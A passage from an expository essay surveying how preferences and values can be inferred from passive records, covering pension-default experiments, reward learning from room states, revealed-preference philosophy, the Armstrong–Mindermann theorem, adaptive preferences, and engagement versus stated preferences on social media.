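share of these who prefer the option = L / (L + 1 − H).

For the company, the first formula gives 37 + 14 = 51 percent as the share of employees who are consistent. The second gives 37/51, so about 73 percent of the consistent employees prefer to be in the plan. The other 49 percent of the workforce would follow either default, and their preferences are unknown.

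The table applies the formulas to several of Madrian and Shea's figures and to Goldin and Reck's somewhat different sample from the same company.

| Employees | L | H | Choose consistently | Of these, prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 86% | 51% | 73% |
| White | 43% | 88% | 55% | 78% |
| Black | 22% | 81% | 41% | 54% |
| All, with L measured a year later | 49% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
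| Goldin and Reck's sample | 49.1% | 85.9% | 63.2% | 77.7% |

The results depend on when behavior is recorded. When Madrian and Shea measured the 37 percent, those employees had been eligible for at most three months. A year later, 49 percent had signed up. Some employees who seemed to be following the default had evidently just not signed up yet.

The method works only if the change of default is exogenous, so that employees hired before and after it have similar preferences. The default must also not change what employees want, which it could do if they take it as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this explains much of the default's effect here, because employees who had not been automatically enrolled did not move toward the default contribution rate after the company introduced it.

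The final assumption is that people who make the same choice under both defaults prefer it. An employee who always puts today's spending first, and later regrets it, might stay out of the plan under either default, and the formulas would count this as a preference for not saving. Goldin and Reck did find, reassuringly, that groups of employees who seemed not to want the plan were much more likely to leave the company within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions, so staying out may have been sensible for them.

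The calculation is impossible with only one default. If the company had always enrolled everyone automatically, an analyst would know that 14 percent had left the plan, but L could be anything from 0 to 86 percent, because nobody ever had to sign up. The share of consistent employees who prefer the plan could also be anything from 0 to 86 percent. Most passive records show behavior under a single default, and many don't show what the default was.

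### Preferences of people who follow the default

Even with two defaults, the formulas describe only the people who choose consistently. All or none of the people in Goldin and Reck's sample who followed the default might have preferred to be in the plan, so the share of all employees who prefer it is between 49.1 percent (L) and 85.9 percent (H). Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how people's preferences relate to their tendency to follow defaults.

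| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| Some people may do the opposite of what the default encourages | 35% to 100% |
| Nobody does the opposite | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolling | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Instead, the two groups have the same preferences | 77.7% |
| Instead, they have the same preferences if they match in pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
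| Instead, people follow the default when too little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The evidence suggests that employees who choose consistently have different preferences from those who do not. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher-paid group was also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. Matching employees by pay and other characteristics accounts for this, but not for differences the company did not record. For example, someone who cares little about retirement may have both a weak preference and little reason to fill in a form.

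One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions shows how much preferences could differ between students who choose consistently and students who would keep either status quo. Given an East Coast and a West Coast option, 80 percent of students chose the East Coast when it was the status quo, and 21 percent chose it when the West Coast was. By Goldin and Reck's formula, 21/(21 + 20), or about half, of the consistent students preferred the East Coast. But 74 percent chose it when neither was the status quo. If that is the true share for all students, about 90 percent of those who would keep either status quo preferred the East Coast. Each version of the question had only 20 to 38 respondents, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

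Researchers can learn what some of the people who follow defaults prefer by making it easier to choose. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, a company wants to use its customers' data. With the original form, 40 percent of customers agree when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. With a simpler form, the figures are 45 and 50 percent.

The share who choose consistently therefore rises from 75 to 95 percent, and the share who consistently agree rises from 40 to 45 percent. Of the 20 percent who choose consistently only with the simpler form, a quarter want to share their data. This inference assumes that the simpler form doesn't change anyone's preference. The preferences of the remaining 5 percent of customers are still unknown. Website logs could contain such changes in form and default if the company kept a record of each.

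### Inferring preferences from an undisturbed room

Objects can also show what people have avoided doing. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably taken care to walk around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. A robot sees a room once, after a person called Alice has been acting in it for some time, and tries to infer what she wants.

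For each possible reward function r, the algorithm considers the states the room could have been in T steps earlier. It simulates how someone with that reward function would have acted, using a model from the same family as the one Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers. It then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as the robot sees it:

P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(s₋T) · Π π_r(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

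Here s₀ is the present state of the room and s₋T is its state T steps earlier. The term π_r(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a person with reward function r takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the last term is the probability that this action leads to the next state. The product runs over the T steps, and the sum runs over every past that ends in s₀. The algorithm favors reward functions that make the present state likely.

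Suppose the quickest way across the room would knock over the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes that path on half of her crossings. If she does care, she takes it by mistake on one crossing in ten. Before looking at the room, the robot considers it equally likely that she cares and that she doesn't.

| Crossings | Chance the vase survives if Alice doesn't care | Chance it survives if she cares | Resulting chance that she cares |
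|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |

The robot has to know roughly how often Alice crossed the room and what she could have done there. If the vase was behind a barrier until yesterday, it would have survived any number of crossings, so the robot should still put the chance that she cares about it at 50 percent. A robot that doesn't know about the barrier would put that chance at 95 percent after five crossings.

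Jeon and colleagues show that this kind of inference also fits their formula for reward-rational choice. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have presumably avoided walking on it, so the robot should too. The state of the room is treated as the option people chose, and the choice set can be every state the room could have been in. That set is even harder to determine than a list of dinners. It may include a worn carpet even if no one could have walked on the carpet because the door to that part of the room was always locked.

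Adding up every possible past is feasible in small grid worlds but not in more complex settings. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses trained models to work backward from the present state and estimate what the person probably did. In a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a particular skill from just one state of an agent performing that skill optimally. This shows that a single snapshot can contain a good deal of information about past behavior. It is weaker evidence about real homes, where people are not optimal and often leave things alone for no particular reason.

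Inertia could cause serious errors in a real home. Suppose Alice has inherited a lamp. A robot might assume that, if she disliked it, she would have a 10 percent chance of getting rid of it each week. A disliked lamp would then have only a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a year, so if the lamp were still there, the robot would be almost certain that she likes it. But if Alice hardly ever thinks about the lamp, the weekly chance might be 0.1 percent. A disliked lamp would then have a 95 percent chance of lasting the year, and its presence would be almost no evidence that she likes it.

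The vase is better evidence of what Alice cares about than the lamp, because it would probably have broken if she had paid no attention to it. A lamp stays where it is whether or not anyone wants it. Similarly, healthy houseplants are better evidence than an old box in the attic. The plants would have died if nobody had watered them, so somebody acted against the default. But that person may not care about the plants, since they may be a tenant whose lease requires watering them.

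Shah and colleagues also conclude that, because people have already arranged a room partly to suit themselves, a robot that changes things is more likely to spoil the arrangement than one that does nothing. Doing nothing can be sensible even if some of the arrangement is accidental, since a robot that leaves an ugly lamp alone does little harm.

A still photo could similarly add to what a video shows. If a photo of Ana's kitchen shows dusty boxes piled against the dishwasher, she probably hasn't used it for some time. A video of her washing dishes one evening could not show that. But the boxes might be there because she dislikes the machine or because it broke last year.

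## From ranked options to values

Suppose a researcher learns that Ana's dishwasher works, that it was empty that evening, and that she thought of using it. She washed the plates by hand anyway. The choice set is now known, and an argument from her choice to her values takes four steps:

1. Ana's choice shows that she ranks washing by hand above using the dishwasher.
2. She ranks them the same way whatever other options she has.
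3. The ranking reflects her own judgment of which is better.
4. That judgment expresses something she values, such as saving water.

Philosophers and economists have objected to every step, and their objections would apply even if researchers knew all the options for every choice.

### Beliefs about the options

Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a full spoonful. An observer who knew what was on the table, but not that Sam had made a mistake, would infer that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful and expect Sam to eat it that way again. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, uses this example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma to show that inferring a preference from a choice also requires knowing the person's beliefs.

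In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000) called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. On Hausman's view, a preference is a state of mind that leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Voters, for example, may prefer that one candidate win, but they can choose only how to vote. Their past votes between two candidates help predict a vote between two others only because they are evidence of what the voters think about policies and personalities.

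Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must describe the options as the person saw them, but still treats a preference as only a choice between options described that way. Described this way, the option Sam chose was a spoonful of avocado cream. Thoma includes a feature in the description whenever the person's belief about whether it is present would change their choice. The attraction of this approach is that researchers can leave open why people choose as they do. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people act from habit, impulse and obligation as well as careful thought, and that economists have applied the same models to rats and pigeons.

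Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice only if the person cares about it, so anyone who follows Thoma's rule is already using information about preferences. That seems right, but it makes little difference to a researcher with a film of Sam's dinner, who either way needs to know what Sam thought the paste was. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, as Thoma's defense holds, the first step of the argument is safer because it claims less, but the third step requires a larger inference. Thoma accepts that a person's reasons have to be inferred from the pattern.

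### Choices that depend on the menu

A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket politely takes nothing, but would have taken one if there had been two. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used this example to argue against the idea that a sensible person's ranking must stay the same from menu to menu. The guest's choices violate property alpha, which requires that an option chosen from a larger menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.

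Besides manners, what a person infers from the available options can cause such reversals. In a version of an example that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The customer doesn't want frog's legs, but infers that a restaurant serving them probably has a cook who can prepare a good steak.

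Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. This complicates inferring values from choices, because the researcher must already know something about table manners to see how the guest's two choices fit together.

The usual reply is to describe the options more finely. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the guest never reverses a ranking. But if every change of menu creates new options, no two choices can conflict, as Sen's fasting example showed. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) similarly argue in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if an option's description includes every feature of the occasion, each option is available only once, so past choices can't guide advice about future ones.

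### Keeping only the rankings that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel propose accepting that some choices conflict and using the rest. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available. This must hold across every menu and across all "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect a judgment of the person's welfare. Examples include which option is the default and the order in which the options appear.

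In the pension example, employees who would make the same choice under either default have an unambiguous ranking, but those who would accept whichever default they were given do not.

These rankings can have gaps but not cycles. Suppose a diner never chose salad when soup was available, never chose pasta when salad was available, and never chose soup when pasta was available. That diner could not choose any dish when offered all three. If only the first two conditions hold, the diner might choose soup from all three dishes but pasta when offered only soup and pasta. Soup then ranks above salad and salad above pasta, but neither soup nor pasta ranks above the other.

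The method depends on where the researcher draws the line between an option and the conditions of choosing it. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so color belongs to the option. The moment of choice counts as a condition because its meaning changes when someone else is choosing. Suppose someone picks fruit for tomorrow's snack, but picks chocolate when tomorrow comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away, and others would trust the later one because the person could then appreciate the chocolate properly. This can't be settled from the choices alone, so Bernheim and Rangel leave fruit and chocolate unranked unless there is a good reason to exclude one of the choices.

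This caution can leave a person's values undetected, as in Sen's example of the guest. The guest takes nothing on one occasion and an apple on the other, so the rule does not rank taking an apple against taking nothing. Anyone familiar with the relevant manners would infer that the guest wanted an apple but cared more about being polite.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) ask whether such incomplete rankings allow welfare economics to do more than approve changes that leave nobody worse off. Many economists get fuller rankings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize this approach for assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's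 framework can withstand Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they respect people's choices.

A further difficulty with passive records is that the absence of reversals means little when the record is short. A researcher who has filmed one dinner will find none. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the choices under study cover every finite menu, and economists usually use an estimated model to predict the missing choices. A ranking is good evidence of a stable preference if it holds across many menus and several defaults, but not if the record contains no choices that could have contradicted it.

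Bernheim and Rangel also don't claim to have found out what people value. They treat choices as a guide to welfare simply because people made them, whether or not those choices reflect some deeper aim. This is a reasonable principle for a government that wants to avoid overruling its citizens, but it skips the third step of the argument.

### Opposite goals that fit the same behavior

The third step fails if Ana is bad at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. They suppose that a researcher knows what a person would do in every situation and what each action would lead to. More observation would therefore add nothing. The researcher still has to divide the behavior into two parts, a reward function R and a decision procedure p that turns the reward function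 into behavior π:

p(R) = π

At least three such pairs fit Ana's behavior perfectly.

| What Ana wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To wash by hand | Does what she wants most | Washes by hand |
| To avoid washing by hand | Does what she wants least | Washes by hand |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Washes by hand |

The second row is an instance of a general construction. For any decision procedure p, define an opposite procedure −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

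−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Whatever goals explain a person's behavior, the opposite goals explain it equally well if the person also decides in the opposite way.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that preferring simpler theories doesn't help here. Reversing both the goals and the procedure adds almost nothing to the program. The fixed routine is probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic account of Ana would have to include her many biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

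Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a loophole in the argument about simplicity. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true description of Ana is the shortest. They argue that this would not happen in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Everyone who studies people makes assumptions. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes someone who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the recent ones. This person may like betting on change. But if we assume that they value money equally however the coin lands, the bet must be a mistake, probably caused by a belief that the other side is "due". That assumption is hard to doubt, even though it doesn't come from the bets.

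Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about one another's goals and errors, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more systematic assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and mental capacity. Habits are then a sensible way to avoid planning, and a long-considered decision is better evidence than a hasty one. This would make it implausible that Ana consistently pursues what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted a version of this idea, in which behavior that looks irrational today made sense in our ancestors' conditions. One reason for their doubt was that this version treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

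Modest assumptions rule out the strangest explanations, so the theorem is no reason to give up on inferring goals. But a larger archive cannot replace those assumptions. They also matter in more ordinary cases, such as deciding whether Ana washes by hand because she likes to or because she has never broken the habit.

### Preferences shaped by past options

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, where people stop wanting what they cannot have.

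Suppose a man grows up in a town without a butcher and comes to think of steak as unpleasant. When a butcher opens, he keeps eating soup every night, even though he knows he could have steak, and he sincerely thinks soup is better. The first three steps of the argument seem to hold, but he may think soup is better only because he could not get steak for most of his life. Listing his current options correctly does not remove the effect of his earlier options on what he prefers.

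This complicates the use of natural experiments. People who keep eating soup after steak arrives prefer soup at that point, but some might have preferred steak if it had always been available.

One reply is that a person's past shapes all their tastes. People who grew up with rice often prefer it to bread, and it would be odd to call that preference false, or to replace it with a researcher's guess about what they would have liked had they grown up in another country. Elster objected to only some kinds of adjustment. He distinguished someone who deliberately learns to be content with less from the fox, which changes its mind without deciding to. He also suggested that necessity cannot have produced a want if the person is free both to act on it and not to.

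That test is less convincing just after an option becomes available, because a taste can outlast the shortage that produced it. It would be better to check whether the man still avoids steak some years later. Even then, if he tries it and comes to like it, a researcher cannot tell from the record whether he discovered an old preference or acquired a new one.

### Clicks and stated wishes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many designers of recommender systems assume the items people engage with most are the ones they find most rewarding. Platform logs are the passive records most likely to include the options people had, so recommender systems are a fair test of how much knowing those options helps in inferring values.

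A 2025 audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm selected with the most recent posts from the accounts each user followed. The algorithm showed users more angry posts and more hostility toward the other political side. Users said its political posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

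This is good evidence that engagement can differ from what people say they want, at least for political posts on one platform. It is weaker evidence that what they say is correct. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to favor posts from the user's own side. People may ask for what they think they ought to read. They may also click on a hostile post because they want to answer it, and a survey about enjoyable posts would miss that considered judgment.

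A user might open a post in the feed but reject it when choosing a feed in advance. By Bernheim and Rangel's standard, this user has no clear ranking. Deciding which choice to trust requires an assumption about when people judge best.

### Why one option ranks above another

Even if Ana's preference for washing by hand passes all these tests, it does not show what she values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another, while values such as honesty, beauty and health are thick because they also describe what is good about the better thing. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a researcher who doesn't know the reasons cannot predict how a preference will carry over to new options in a way the person would endorse.

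| Ana's reason for washing by hand | If she had a silent dishwasher | If she had one that used less water |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is noisy | Uses it | Washes by hand |
| She wants to save water | Washes by hand | Uses it |
| She enjoys washing up | Washes by hand | Washes by hand |

A researcher who saw Ana's choices with several dishwashers could work out her reason from them if the candidate reasons were few and known in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, which learns how well different acts serve each of several values and how much weight each person gives to each value. But the researchers supply the names of the values, assume that values are the main guide to behavior, and tested the method only in two simulations, one about firefighters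 and one about choosing routes through a road network. The method can help to measure known values, but a value missing from the list would not appear in the results.

A weighted sum also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. But they have to live somewhere, and a record of where they live will look like a preference for one of the two.

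Some values also depend on events before the recording began. A woman who drives across town to water a neighbor's plants may enjoy gardening or may be keeping a promise. Ordinary reward functions are poorly suited to promises because they score each situation and act separately, and the promise may no longer be visible in the situation. Researchers can add the promise to the description of the situation if they know about it, but a camera in the neighbor's garden would not have recorded the conversation in which she made it.

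Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, combines the evaluations as far as possible, and then acts. They doubt that decisions alone provide enough information to infer the earlier stages, and suggest also using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "honest" from text. This could help a researcher recognize a helpful act, but it does not show how much a particular person cares about helpfulness.

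### Reasons, regret, praise and blame in text

Text avoids some of the problems of inferring values from choices, because people write about what matters to them even when they have no choice to make. A prisoner may write often about missing the sea, and a starving person can write about food. A reader can infer what matters to them without knowing what options they had.

| Remark | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
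|---|---|---|
| "I wash by hand to save water" | Saving water counts in favor of an act | The writer may have thought of the reason afterward |
| "I should have visited her" | The writer's choice went against their own judgment | Later events may have changed that judgment |
| "He never lied to a customer" | The writer admires honesty | Politeness may require the praise |
| "You could have called" | The writer expects people to keep in touch | The other person may have had no phone |

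Regret is especially useful because it can reveal a mistake that isn't visible from the choice alone. Blame is sometimes evidence about what options were available too, since people usually blame others only for things they think those others could have avoided.

A common objection to stated reasons is that people often invent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories in which reasons typically justify actions rather than cause them. They reply that justifications are still useful for learning which grounds for action a person would defend. That reply works if the goal is to learn what Ana would endorse, but less well if it is to predict what she will do with a new dishwasher, since an invented reason might not influence her.

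People's accounts of their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which the order of questions changed the answers, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. They also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, so two researchers from different backgrounds could read the same diary and attribute different values to its writer.

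Writing is behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. Someone who wanted to mislead every reader could produce the same diary as an honest writer. That the diary is mostly sincere is another assumption that cannot be proved from the text, though sincerity is more plausible in a private diary than in a job application.

People can also praise a value without giving anything up for it. A speaker may call someone both honest and kind in a eulogy without showing which quality the speaker would put first when the truth would hurt. The speaker's answer to a dying friend who asked for the truth would be better evidence of that priority, if the researcher knew what else the speaker could have said.
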